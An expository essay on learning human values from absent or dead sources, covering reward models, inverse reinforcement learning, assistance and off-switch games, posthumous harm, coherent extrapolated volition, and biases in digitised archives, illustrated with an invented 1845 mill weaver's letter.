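# Learning human values from people who can no longer object to the interpretation

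## How machines learn values, and what an objection adds

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that uses evidence such as people's choices, ratings, behaviour or writing to model what they want. Developers use it to make AI systems act as people would like, a goal called alignment. Most of its methods are designed for people who are present and can respond, for example by rating an answer, pushing a robot's arm aside, or telling an assistant that it has misunderstood. But much of the evidence comes from people who can do none of this. Developers train language models on books, letters and court records whose authors have died, and on collections of text in which some living groups barely appear.

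An absent source is a person or group whose words or traces are used as evidence of their values but who cannot comment on that use. A reading is one possible interpretation of what a source valued, and an objection is the source's own statement that a reading is wrong. How much machines can learn from absent sources depends on how heavily the ordinary methods of learning values rely on objections.

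In an invented example, a weaver in a cotton mill writes to a newspaper in 1845 that no wage makes up for the evenings she loses at the loom. Her letter fits two readings of what mill workers like her wanted: shorter hours even at lower pay (reading A), or shorter hours only if their pay stayed the same (reading B). She is no longer alive, so nobody can ask her which is right.

### Comparisons and reward models

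The usual way to collect preferences is to show someone two answers to the same question and record which one they pick. Chatbot developers gather many of these comparisons, fit a model to them, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Its statistical core is the Bradley–Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers an item of strength p to one of strength q is

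p / (p + q)

With strengths of 4 and 1, the judge picks the stronger item 80% of the time. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r and q = e^s, the formula becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(r − s))

and only the gap between the two scores counts. A reward model is a neural network, often a language model with a small extra layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns such a score. Training adjusts the network until its score gaps make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score would change none of the predictions, which is one reason why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against taking its raw score for an absolute utility.

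The comparisons have their own weaknesses. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points out that annotators work under instructions, within a culture and under time pressure. They may reward a long answer because it looks helpful, or a confident one that is wrong. Suppose that annotators today compare two summaries of the weaver's letter, one based on reading A and the other on reading B. The reward model will learn which summary the annotators find more convincing, without any comparisons from the weaver.

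Preferring something also differs from valuing it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call approaches "preferentist" if they treat preferences as an adequate representation of human values. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. The weaver might put hours above pay because the work is ruining her health, or because she wants to see her children before they sleep. Either reason produces the same ranking, but a shorter shift that runs through the night might satisfy the first and not the second.

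In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues scored 94 papers on value alignment, published between 2016 and 2024, against thirteen questions. They found that 82% of the papers used preferences in place of values, about 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% named no specific group whose values the system should follow. Ouyang and colleagues were a rare exception in naming a group. They trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and wrote that they had aligned it to "mostly our labelers and researchers".

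These percentages are rough. Smart and colleagues found their papers by following citations to four well-known works on human feedback, which probably biases the sample towards preference methods. Their annotators also agreed only about 80% of the time on whether a paper stated whose values it meant. Even with a generous allowance for both problems, readers of most of the papers cannot work out who is missing from the data.

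### Goals inferred from behaviour

People also reveal something of what they want through their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a record of behaviour. The reward function is the numerical goal that the behaviour would best serve. Because people make mistakes, many versions assume that a person picks an option with probability proportional to e^(β × reward). At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of goals that make the observed behaviour likely and lowers the probability of goals that do not. Some assumption about how people choose is necessary because behaviour alone cannot determine their preferences.

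*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and even switching a robot off are all choices from a set of options, although often nobody has written the set down. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so their choice gives information about what they want. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst who guesses the options wrongly may infer the wrong reward.

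This risk is hard to reduce for the dead, who can't explain their choices as a living person easily could. Suppose the mill's wage book shows our weaver working twelve hours a day for years. If a mill down the road offered ten hours at lower pay, her staying is evidence against reading A. But if every mill in the district ran for twelve hours, she had only one option. Every goal then predicts the same behaviour, so the wage book isn't evidence for or against any reading.

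### What a correction is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to build helpful machines. The first is that a robot that adopted its owner's desire for coffee would try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by making the robot's goal the owner's satisfaction. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes that people act as though nobody were learning from them, but brewing coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to do it.

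Their alternative, which later work calls an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In one of their examples, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Working alone, a human who values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48 would make two paperclips. A robot that began with no idea of her tastes, and assumed she was only maximising the value of her own two items, would infer a strong liking for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. The weaver, writing for newspaper readers in 1845, could not have adapted her letter to a machine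 in this way.

Passive watching measurably limits what a machine can learn about a person's goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call this limit an inference ceiling. When an action is equally likely under two goals, seeing it does not change the machine's belief about which one the person has. They work through a case in which a person and a robot build one of two block shapes, X or Y. At the crucial step, shape X requires the next block at the side, while shape Y allows it at the side or on top. If the person wants X but the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of Y, the robot will build Y whatever the person does, because even a block at the side cannot raise its belief in X above one half. A robot that interprets moves as deliberate hints can avoid this, provided that the person is there to give them.

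Assistance games stayed very small for years because they required so much computation. That changed when Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10^400 possible goals. In one episode, the assistant made the walls too tall, and after the player broke a single block, it removed the other excess blocks. The assistant cut a simulated player's building actions from about 200 to 158, and it also saved real players a significant number of actions. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gave learning methods for both sides when the game repeats over many rounds. All of this work assumes that the human will act again.

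*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, uses a simple model to show the value of a single correction. A robot has a plan worth U to a person, but does not know whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the plan and wait for the person's decision. A rational person lets good plans proceed and stops bad ones, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a positive and a negative U.

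Suppose the plan has a 75% chance of being worth +1 and a 25% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5. Waiting for the person's decision raises this by 0.25, to 0.75, because the person blocks the plan in the bad cases.

That gain has two conditions. The person must be a reasonable judge; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. The person's response must also depend on U. If it came from a fixed distribution, unrelated to whether the plan was good, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. A dead author is an extreme case, since she cannot press the switch whether the plan is good or bad, and a machine gains nothing by waiting for her verdict.

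### The weaver's silence

The same point holds for interpretation, and we can use the invented letter to illustrate it with numbers. Suppose the text makes reading A 75% likely and reading B 25% likely. Suppose also that a living author who saw the interpretation would object 80% of the time if it were wrong. She would still object 10% of the time if it were right, because people mishear or dislike the wording.

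| What happens after someone proposes reading A | Chance if A is right | Chance if A is wrong | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living author objects | 10% | 80% | 27% |
| A living author does not object | 90% | 20% | 93% |
| A dead author is silent | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The middle row comes from multiplying each starting belief by the chance of silence, which gives 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 for reading A and 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 for reading B. The probability of A after silence is therefore 0.675 / 0.725, or 93%. For an objection, the products are 0.075 and 0.20, so the probability of A falls to 27%. Someone who keeps A after silence and switches to B after an objection will be right 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% without feedback, so one fallible chance to object halves the error rate.

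The dead weaver will be silent whichever reading is correct, so her silence favors neither and A stays at 75%. The danger is that a system will treat her silence as it would a living author's. Experience with living users might well support a rule that unchallenged readings are usually right. If the system applied that rule when reading the letter, it would raise A to 93% after one use and, if it counted each silence as fresh evidence, to 98% after two, despite having no new evidence.

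How much of the lost feedback anyone can recover depends on who is absent. A known dead author, such as the weaver who signed the letter, may have left a diary or other letters. These can raise or lower the 75%, but the author wrote none of them in response to the interpretation.

Learning the values of a whole dead population, such as the mill workers of the 1840s, is harder still, because reading A may be true of some workers and false of others. A reading of one letter that is 75% likely to be correct is weak evidence about all of them. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied machines that serve many people with widely differing payoffs, and noted that impossibility theorems from voting theory can apply there. They worried that living participants would misrepresent their wishes to sway the machine. The mill workers could hardly have had that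 motive, but they cannot tell anyone how to balance the young spinner's interests against those of the father of six.

Living people whom the data leave out differ from the dead because they could object if the question reached them. With the same numbers, but with only one objection in ten reaching the developers, silence has a probability of 99% if reading A is right and 92% if it is wrong, so it raises belief in A only from 75% to 76%. Developers can get better evidence by asking the group, and they lose that evidence if they treat its members as though they were dead.

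### Preferences left behind in a room

Learning with no feedback at all can sometimes work. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration, based on the observation that people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves. In its main example, a robot enters a room where Alice has been moving about. She asks it to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its path. The robot never saw Alice act, but it can see that the vase is intact and infer that she has probably been avoiding it.

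The algorithm takes a candidate set of goals and examines every sequence of moves by which Alice could have left the room in its present state. It calculates how probable each sequence would be if she had those goals, then adds up the probabilities. The total is the probability of finding the room in this state given those goals, and the algorithm searches for the goals that make it largest. If Alice had not cared about vases, many of her likely routes would have broken this one, so the intact vase is evidence that she did care. The carpet would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it, so it is much less informative.

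In small grid worlds, the method kept the robot away from the vase. It also led the robot to harvest apples without instructions after the robot found two already in a basket. The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The algorithm inferred no preference about the vase, and the robot walked straight through it. Shah and colleagues called some of their assumptions unrealistic, including that the robot knows in advance how the environment works and which features might matter.

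*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed some of these limits. It replaced the exhaustive sum with samples that run backwards in time from the observed state, which made it possible to use a physics simulator. From a single frame of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the system learned to balance fairly well. Results on other tasks were mixed. Given one frame of the cheetah running backwards, the system scored 5,730, while a cruder method that favoured similar-looking states scored 12,443.

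Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, used techniques from computer graphics to infer goals from a single snapshot. Their algorithm needed about ten samples per goal, where an earlier method had taken over 300,000. In three studies its answers matched those of human viewers, but viewers may share a wrong idea of what the person wanted.

A historical record resembles Alice's room in some respects, and the known problems with inferring values from the room also apply to the record. Workers who never had a chance to trade pay for hours are like the far-away vase, because the record holds no evidence of what they would have chosen. Lindner and colleagues add the case of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. They also concede that their model attributes the state of the world to one person when many people shape it. Owners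 and competing mills, as well as weavers, shaped the twelve-hour day in the mill's wage book. An algorithm that attributed it to the weavers alone would infer that they liked long hours.

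## Deciding what the absent are consulted for

Whether a reading counts as a misreading depends on its purpose. Someone today might consult the weaver's letter because the weaver has a claim to get what she wanted, because the letter is evidence of what people in general value, or because it shows what people valued in 1845, which helps to trace how values change. An error that makes the letter useless for one of these purposes may be harmless for another.

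If the weaver has a claim, what matters is what she herself wanted, however unusual. Suppose she would have accepted shorter hours only at the same pay (reading B). Then someone who acts on reading A fails her, and the fact that most of her workmates held A does not excuse this.

If her letter is read as evidence about shared values, the choice between A and B matters less, because she valued her evenings on either reading. A worse mistake would be to treat her circumstances as her values. She may have held B because her family could not eat on any less, and a reader who concludes that people care more about money than time has mistaken her poverty for a preference. Among thousands of letters, misreading one does little damage, as long as the errors are not all biased in the same direction. Developers who train language models on old books mostly use the dead as evidence about shared values,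 whether or not they say so.

Tracing how values change requires an accurate difference between two periods, even if the figure for each period is wrong. Suppose that 30% of mill workers would have traded pay for time in 1845 and 40% in 1895 (both figures are invented). If a method overestimates both figures by 15 points, the estimated rise is still ten points, which is correct. If it overestimates only the 1845 figure, by ten points, perhaps because older prose is harder to interpret, the estimates show no change. ProgressGym, a collection of language models trained on text from successive centuries, is an attempt to use the historical record to trace change.

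### Whether the dead have claims

If the weaver has a claim, what people do now can be good or bad for her, or at least wrong her. The difficulty is that she no longer exists. In 1984 the philosopher George Pitcher asked how anyone could wrong "so much dust", a line Franchitti quotes in *I Owe It to Her*. Pitcher answered, as Hauskeller (2017) explains, that the victim is the person who used to be alive.

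*Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025), a survey of the debate, argues that this does not require a present cause to have a past effect, although it seems to. Suppose Mia smokes what she announces is her last cigarette, then smokes again five years later. Her lapse makes it true that the earlier cigarette was not her last, but it does not change that cigarette. Similarly, if Zed wants to be cremated and his family buries him, the burial makes it true that Zed, while alive, had a desire that would go unfulfilled. Defenders of posthumous harm often add that this was true all along, although nobody knew it yet.

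The account assumes that it is bad for people when their desires go unfulfilled, even if they never find out. The usual support is Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back. He seems unfortunate even if he never suffers for it, and if he is, the fact that the dead know nothing is not enough to show that they cannot be harmed. Philosophers who think that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for anyone reject the example. Others accept that the living can be harmed without feeling it, but insist that a victim must exist at the time of the harm. In the 1970s, Joel Feinberg tried to meet that requirement by treating a person's interests as the victim, since interests might outlast the person. He gave this up in 1984 because it made each interest look like "a little person in its own right", and came to think that the victim is the person as they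 were before death.

Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, raises a different problem. Rosa has a superb life and dies content at a hundred, with one weak wish that people say only good things about her whenever they mention her after her death. Her neighbours start a cult that speaks ill of her every day for perhaps thousands of years. If each insult harms her a little, and harms add up, the total eventually outweighs everything good in her life, which means her life was not worth living. Kultgen finds this unacceptable and rejects posthumous harm altogether. Defenders of posthumous harm could reply that a desire can fail only once, or that such harm has an upper limit, but Kultgen argues against both replies. The case is a warning for any system that would add up the wishes of the dead, because the dead are numerous and their wishes do not expire.

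People may also have duties towards the dead that do not depend on harm. Heathwood points out that burying Zed might break a promise or violate his rights. Another argument, from self-interest, is that people live more easily if they can expect others to carry out their wishes after they die, and that each generation that honours such wishes strengthens the expectation for the next. Sceptics answer that later generations need not reciprocate, and that people today are right to defy many of their ancestors' firmest wishes, for example about race and sexuality.

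Misinterpreting the absent may itself wrong them. Heathwood quotes Kant's view that anyone who repeats an evil falsehood about him a century later "injures me right now". If Kant was right, a system that attributes an ugly opinion to the weaver that she never held has wronged her, regardless of why it consulted her.

### Which of their wishes would count

Even if the dead have claims, most of their recorded wishes require nobody to act. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen considers only past preferences about the present or the future. The weaver's wish for free evenings is not one of these, because it concerned her own working life. By the time she died, it had either been met or could no longer be. Her claims would have to come from other wishes, perhaps that nobody publish her private letters, or that no mill ever again put children on a night shift.

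Some of these may not count either. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a grave illness and strongly hoping for a cure. He found it implausible that his own life would go better if the stranger later recovered and he never heard of it, so he suggested counting only desires about one's own life. By that rule the weaver has a claim about her letters but none about the children, however strongly she felt. Heathwood describes an alternative that counts a person's aims, meaning the things they acted to bring about. If the weaver had campaigned against night shifts for children, this rule would restore her claim.

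People also outgrow wishes. Richard Brandt gave the example of a six-year-old boy who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. Few people would think he loses anything by skipping the ride if he no longer wants it at fifty. Parfit explained this by arguing that many desires have an unstated condition, so the boy wants the ride only if he still wants it at fifty. A wish about burial has no such condition, because everyone who has one knows they won't be there to want it. Heathwood doubts that this explains every case, because the fifty-year-old could ignore the boy's wish even if the boy had insisted on the ride whether or not he later lost interest.

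An interpreter who takes claims seriously must therefore also find out whether the author meant a wish to hold even after a change of mind or circumstances. Letters to newspapers seldom include enough to tell, for example, whether the weaver would still have wanted a shorter working day for her great-grandchildren after better machines had made the work light.

Deciding how much weight to give a surviving wish is harder still. *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences* (Bykvist, 2003) addresses this question, and Rønnow-Rasmussen considers whether past preferences should always, sometimes or never weigh as much as present ones of equal strength.

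- **Never.** This would follow if value lay only in the pleasure of seeing a preference come true. But people want many things that they may never witness, such as their children's happiness.
- **Always.** Tom has inherited the family home and does not mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale and now mildly favours one. If only strength counts, Tom should keep the house to satisfy a wish that his sister has abandoned. Taken to the extreme, a world with no people in it, but full of things the dead had wanted, could be better than a world of living people enjoying themselves.
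- **Sometimes, or at a discount.** This sounds sensible, but Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no principled basis for the discount and concludes that the problem remains unsolved for preference utilitarians, who judge acts by how well they satisfy preferences.

The problem is most serious for a theory, or a machine, that has to give every preference an exact weight. A family deciding whether to publish the weaver's letters needs to know only that her wish counts for something and that a living person's serious need can outweigh it.

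In *Orthodoxy* (1908), G. K. Chesterton called tradition "the democracy of the dead" and objected to denying people a vote merely because they had died. If the dead literally had votes, they would far outnumber the living, who make up less than a tenth of the roughly 100 billion people ever born. But Chesterton also trusted the good sense of ordinary people, which is a reason to listen to the dead even if they have no claims on us. Whether we treat their opinions as votes or as testimony affects how we count them. If a thousand people all copied their opinion from one sermon, they would still have a thousand votes, but their testimony would be worth little more than the sermon.

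### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a well-known proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do, gives the dead no vote. In one example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful person would want Fred to have box B, since he would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky calls this better-informed wish Fred's volition. Extrapolating further means asking what Fred would want if he also thought faster, had grown up longer in the company of others, and were more the person he wishes he were.

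The AI would model people's minds, apply these changes to the models and act where the resulting wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates should include those who have died. Yudkowsky had asked in a 2004 paper whether the past should "have a veto over the future", but by the past he meant the AI's programmers, who might want to preview its plans before letting it act. He feared that they would reject a good future because it shocked them, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. This fear, which resembles the dead-hand objection to old constitutions, is a reason to discount past people's horror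 at how things turned out, but it doesn't settle whether their wishes should count at all.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky edited with others, limits the proposal to people now alive. It concedes that two of its reasons for leaving out other beings don't apply to the dead. Some of the dead, such as I. J. Good, an early theorist of self-improving machines, contributed to the project, and their wishes would probably be less alien to us than those of animals or extraterrestrials. The entry's reason for excluding the dead is political. "The people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that includes everyone in the current political process, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" for leaving him out. If a supermajority of the living people whose wishes are extrapolated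 thought it fair to include him, the AI could do so later.

Taken alone, the remark about Szilard makes a person's inclusion depend on their power to protest. Yet the entry also includes very young children, uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients whom medicine could one day revive, none of whom can protest either. It gives four reasons for including them:

- **Ignoring them seems worse than ignoring the dead.** Many people will agree, but this restates the intuition that needs defending.
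- **Their relatives might take offence.** So might the relatives of the dead.
- **It keeps the boundary simple.** A commenter on the entry disagreed, noting that others could propose equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, or weight in proportion to current influence, and that none of these is an obvious point of agreement. Cryonics patients also blur the line, since the law counts them as dead.
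- **They will be present in the future that the AI shapes.** This is much the best of the four, because it identifies a real difference between an infant and Szilard.

The last reason concerns who has something at stake, not protest. It rules out the dead only if nothing that happens now can be good or bad for them, and Pitcher and the later Feinberg held that some things can be. If they were right, the dead have a stake, and the case for excluding them must be that their stake is too small or too hard to measure.

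Leaving the matter to the extrapolated wishes of the living is not neutral either. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that designers cannot simply let an AI decide whose interests count, because they must choose whose wishes it starts from. If a laboratory extrapolated only its chief executive's wishes, everyone else would matter only as far as the executive cared about them. The dead would depend on the living in the same way. Moret would include animals and possible digital minds, but only present and future beings that the AI can affect, so the dead would still be excluded.

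Such an AI could still learn from what the dead wrote. Its extrapolated versions of living people are supposed to know more than those people do now, and that could include what the weaver told her newspaper. But when a reader asked Yudkowsky whether the method would treat current and historical people as data and extend the trends, he replied that he was thinking instead of a detailed model of each individual mind.

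### Authors who were cruel or mistaken

Extrapolation is most tempting when an author's wishes are ugly. Suppose the weaver's letter goes on to blame Irish newcomers for the long hours, which she believes they asked for, and demands that the mill dismiss them all. The mill's records show that the owner set the hours before any of the newcomers arrived. If her demand depended on the mistake, correcting it is like telling Fred about box B, and a reader could fairly conclude that she wanted a shorter day. If she simply hated the Irish, correcting her beliefs about the mill would not remove the demand, and the interpreter could remove it only by imagining a kinder woman.

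Yudkowsky calls this difference "distance." An extrapolation is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, medium if they would first need a long education, and long if they would find the result incomprehensible. He advises people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and to accept the friend's disagreement if it persists after hearing the argument.

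This safeguard depends on Fred's ability to object. A living weaver could look at the mill's records and then drop her demand or repeat it. An interpreter can keep correcting the dead weaver for as long as they like, and the corrected version of her will probably end up agreeing with the interpreter.

We cannot check an interpretation of the 1845 weaver's values against her original opinions. Arbital's entry describes a hypothetical case in which ancient Greeks design an AI on Yudkowsky's plan, preview the result and are horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle. Their horror does not show that the extrapolation went wrong. Similarly, if the weaver would have hated her corrected self, the interpreter may have overreached or may have been right, and finding out which would take a long conversation with her.

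The correction may still be right, and how far to take it depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to decide what claims the weaver herself has, there is no need to invent a kinder wish for her. Heathwood notes that defenders of posthumous harm can exclude desires for things that are not worth wanting, such as setting fire to a cat for fun, and on that view the weaver's hatred creates no claim. Yudkowsky's plan also calls for more caution in acting on a distant extrapolation than in using one as a reason to hold back. By the same reasoning, doubts about what a better-informed weaver would say are a good reason not to carry out her demand, but a poor reason to pursue a new one in her name.

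An interpreter looking for shared values can separate a letter writer's complaint about the hours from her mistake about who set them. Hatred is harder to handle because it may appear in a thousand letters. That would show that it was common, but not that it should be built into a machine.

Someone tracing how values changed should leave the letter uncorrected, because its hostility is part of the data. If a model removed it, people in 1845 would appear to have thought much as people do now. The trend would not show which direction is better, since, as Arbital's entry puts it, "not every change is an improvement".

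A project that uses the same letter for more than one purpose should keep the author's wish as written and store any correction separately, with the reason for it.

| Purpose | What must be right | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying the author's own claims | What this person wanted, and whether she meant the wish to outlast her | She does not get what she wanted, or living people make sacrifices for a wish she never had |
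| Learning what people value | Which values are widely shared, as opposed to poverty, false beliefs or copied opinions | A system applies one group's situation or prejudices to everyone |
| Tracing how values change | The difference between periods, without modern corrections | A flaw in the method looks like moral change, or real change disappears |

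## Finding out whose words survived, and through whose hands

Suppose a researcher searches a digital newspaper archive and finds 300 letters from mill workers of the 1840s, 200 of which ask for shorter hours even at lower pay (reading A). Both numbers are invented. The two-thirds proportion depends not only on what mill workers wanted but also on which workers could write, which letters editors printed, which newspapers libraries kept, and which pages a company later scanned, so it may not match the proportion of all mill workers who held A.

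Historians call the remedy source criticism. Before they believe a record, they ask who made it, when, why and for whom. A campaigner might have written the weaver's letter under a worker's name, or an editor might have cut the sentence about wages. A researcher can at least look for her name in the mill's wage book.

### Where the gaps come from

Trouillot (1995), in *Silencing the Past*, identified four moments when silences enter history: when people create sources, when archivists assemble them, when historians retrieve some of them to tell a story, and when later generations decide which stories matter. These moments overlap in practice, but it is useful to separate them because different silences need different remedies. To write about a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, a former slave, Trouillot only needed to rearrange evidence from documents he already had. Looking for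 overlooked facts would not have remedied Western historians' wider neglect of the revolution, because people at the time had found a successful slave revolution unthinkable and their records already treated it as insignificant.

Gaps at the first moment are the hardest to repair. The mill's owner kept a wage book to work out what he owed, so it records the workers' hours but not what they wanted. Trouillot uses a strike to show how much such a record leaves out. A list of absent workers cannot establish a strike, since they might all have agreed to stay home if it snowed heavily. To call it a strike, a historian needs some evidence of what the workers thought they were doing.

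For a digital archive, a researcher can turn Trouillot's account into five questions: who could write, whom editors published, what libraries kept, what someone scanned, and what the software could read. Together the answers determine the inclusion probability, which is the chance that a given person's views left a trace in the surviving record. Suppose that 10% of weavers sent a newspaper a single letter and the rest sent none. Editors printed a fifth of the letters, libraries kept half of the newspapers, and companies scanned a fifth of those. If the software then read 80% of the scanned letters well enough for a search to find them, a weaver chosen at random had an inclusion probability of

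0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.0016

or 16 in 10,000.

A low figure isn't necessarily a problem, because a random 16 in every 10,000 weavers would make a decent sample. But the sample is biased if the chance of their words surviving differs between people who would have given different answers. Suppose the workers were evenly split between A and B, but editors were twice as likely to print a letter that favoured A, perhaps because it sounded less greedy. Two thirds of the printed letters would then favour A, as in the researcher's 300. Weighting can sometimes correct this imbalance, but only if someone knows roughly how large it is.

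### From newsprint to data

The British Newspaper Archive contains more than 92 million pages, but this is less than a fifth of the newspapers in the British Library. In *Whose news?*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) found a way to check how representative the digitised newspapers are. From 1846, a trade directory for advertisers listed each British newspaper's price, area of circulation and professed politics. It included newspapers whether or not they were later digitised, so Beelen and colleagues could compare the digital collection, as it stood in 2021, with the press that had once existed.

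The collection covered an estimated 20% of the titles. For almost the whole period, Liberal newspapers' share of the collection was roughly ten percentage points higher than their share of the press. Conservative newspapers were also overrepresented, but by less, while neutral and independent ones were usually underrepresented by about five points. The early scanning projects served academics and favoured the party press. About a third of the way through, the selection shifted towards neutral newspapers, as the projects began to cater for people researching their families and towns. Two researchers who used the archive in different years may therefore have worked with quite different samples.

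Whether a collection is biased also depends on what it ought to resemble. Beelen and colleagues compared the mix of political labels with several targets, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. A collection with one Liberal newspaper for every nine Conservative ones would score about 0.15 against an even split. Radical newspapers were under-represented when the target gave more room to minority views, but not when it was the press as it actually was.

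The second result matters more for the mill workers. Working-class people were a large majority of the Victorian population, but few newspapers catered for them, so even a perfectly representative sample of the press would mostly leave them out. The directory also has faults, since publishers chose their own political labels (one London newspaper gave five in a few years). The comparison counts titles, not copies or readers.

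Searching the words on a scanned page requires optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of a page into text. Beelen and colleagues found OCR errors when they listed the words most distinctive of each kind of newspaper. Errors made up 42.5% of the Liberal list and 1.5% of the Conservative list. They made up 38% of the list for newspapers that cost a penny or less, and under 1% for more expensive ones. These percentages cover only the distinctive words, so they don't measure how much of a whole page is misread. They do show that the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of newspaper, possibly because of poor paper and ink, so a search for "wages" could easily miss a weaver's letter in a cheap newspaper and find a mill owner's reply in an expensive one.

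Systems built on language models can read old documents with far fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice than an obvious mistake like "yeeterday". *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o on Russian manuscripts from the 18th and 19th centuries, in which 59% of the errors involved characters from the wrong period, so the output looked historical even where it was wrong. The survey also found that Black newspapers are under-represented in the benchmarks that developers use to compare OCR systems, so a high score is a poor guide to how well a system will read those newspapers.

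Developers inherit all these gaps when they build a historical language model, which is trained on text from before a chosen date. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack criticise Talkie, a chatbot trained on English text from before 1931. Its developers used printed material such as books, newspapers, patents and case law, and one of them explained that the cutoff date avoided almost all legal difficulties. Polay and colleagues object that many people's words never reached print, that much of what did is still not online, and that most scanned handwriting has no transcription. When the chatbot calls women intellectually inferior, a casual user may think everyone believed this in 1930, though it may be the opinion of the elite men who wrote most of the text.

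Asking several models helps little. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four language models from four organisations misrepresented the world's writing systems in the same way. It attributes the shared errors to the written record, in which outsiders have described minority scripts for five centuries. The organisations may also have collected many of the same web pages, which would be a simpler explanation. Either way, agreement among four models about the mill workers should count as closer to one source than four. The paper recommends adding descriptions of the scripts by the people who use them, which is slow but possible. That remedy isn't available for the weavers of 1845, who can't write anything new.

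### Estimating what has gone

Researchers can sometimes use surviving texts to estimate how many were lost. One method comes from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species live in a forest, including those no one has seen. In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) applied it to medieval tales of heroes and knights, such as the romances about King Arthur. They treated each tale as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. Across six languages, they counted 3,648 manuscripts of 799 works; 326 of the works survived in a single manuscript and 143 in exactly two.

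If nearly every tale survived in dozens of copies, few others would have vanished completely. If many survive in only one, plenty of others have probably dropped to none. The estimator, called Chao1, turns this intuition into a number:

lost works ≈ (1 − 1/n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here n is the number of manuscripts, f₁ is the number of works with one manuscript, and f₂ is the number with two. The estimate is 326² / (2 × 143), or about 371 lost works. This implies that there were originally roughly 1,170 works, of which 68.3% survive.

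The formula is easiest to understand if every work has the same average number of surviving copies, λ, and copies survive independently. The proportions of works with zero, one and two copies are then about e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Squaring the middle one and dividing by twice the last gives e^−λ, the proportion with no copies. In reality some works were far more popular than others, so the formula tends to underestimate the number of lost works, and its estimate of the survival rate is an upper bound.

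To estimate how many manuscripts were lost, Kestemont and colleagues calculated how many more someone would have to find before every lost work had turned up at least once. They estimated that there were originally about 40,600 manuscripts, of which 9.0% survive. This survival rate is also an upper limit, but it fits with older estimates of around 7% from medieval library catalogues. The survival of works varied widely by language, with 38.6% of the English works surviving compared with 81.0% of the Irish ones.

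Such differences arise partly because scribes spread their copying more evenly in some literatures than in others. Medieval French literature was large, but many of its works existed in few copies, which made them easy to lose. If each manuscript has a 9% chance of surviving, a tale with twenty copies has an 85% chance that at least one survives. The same arithmetic applies to opinions. An unpopular view that few people copied is likely to disappear even if nobody tries to suppress it, and the past will look more unanimous than it was.

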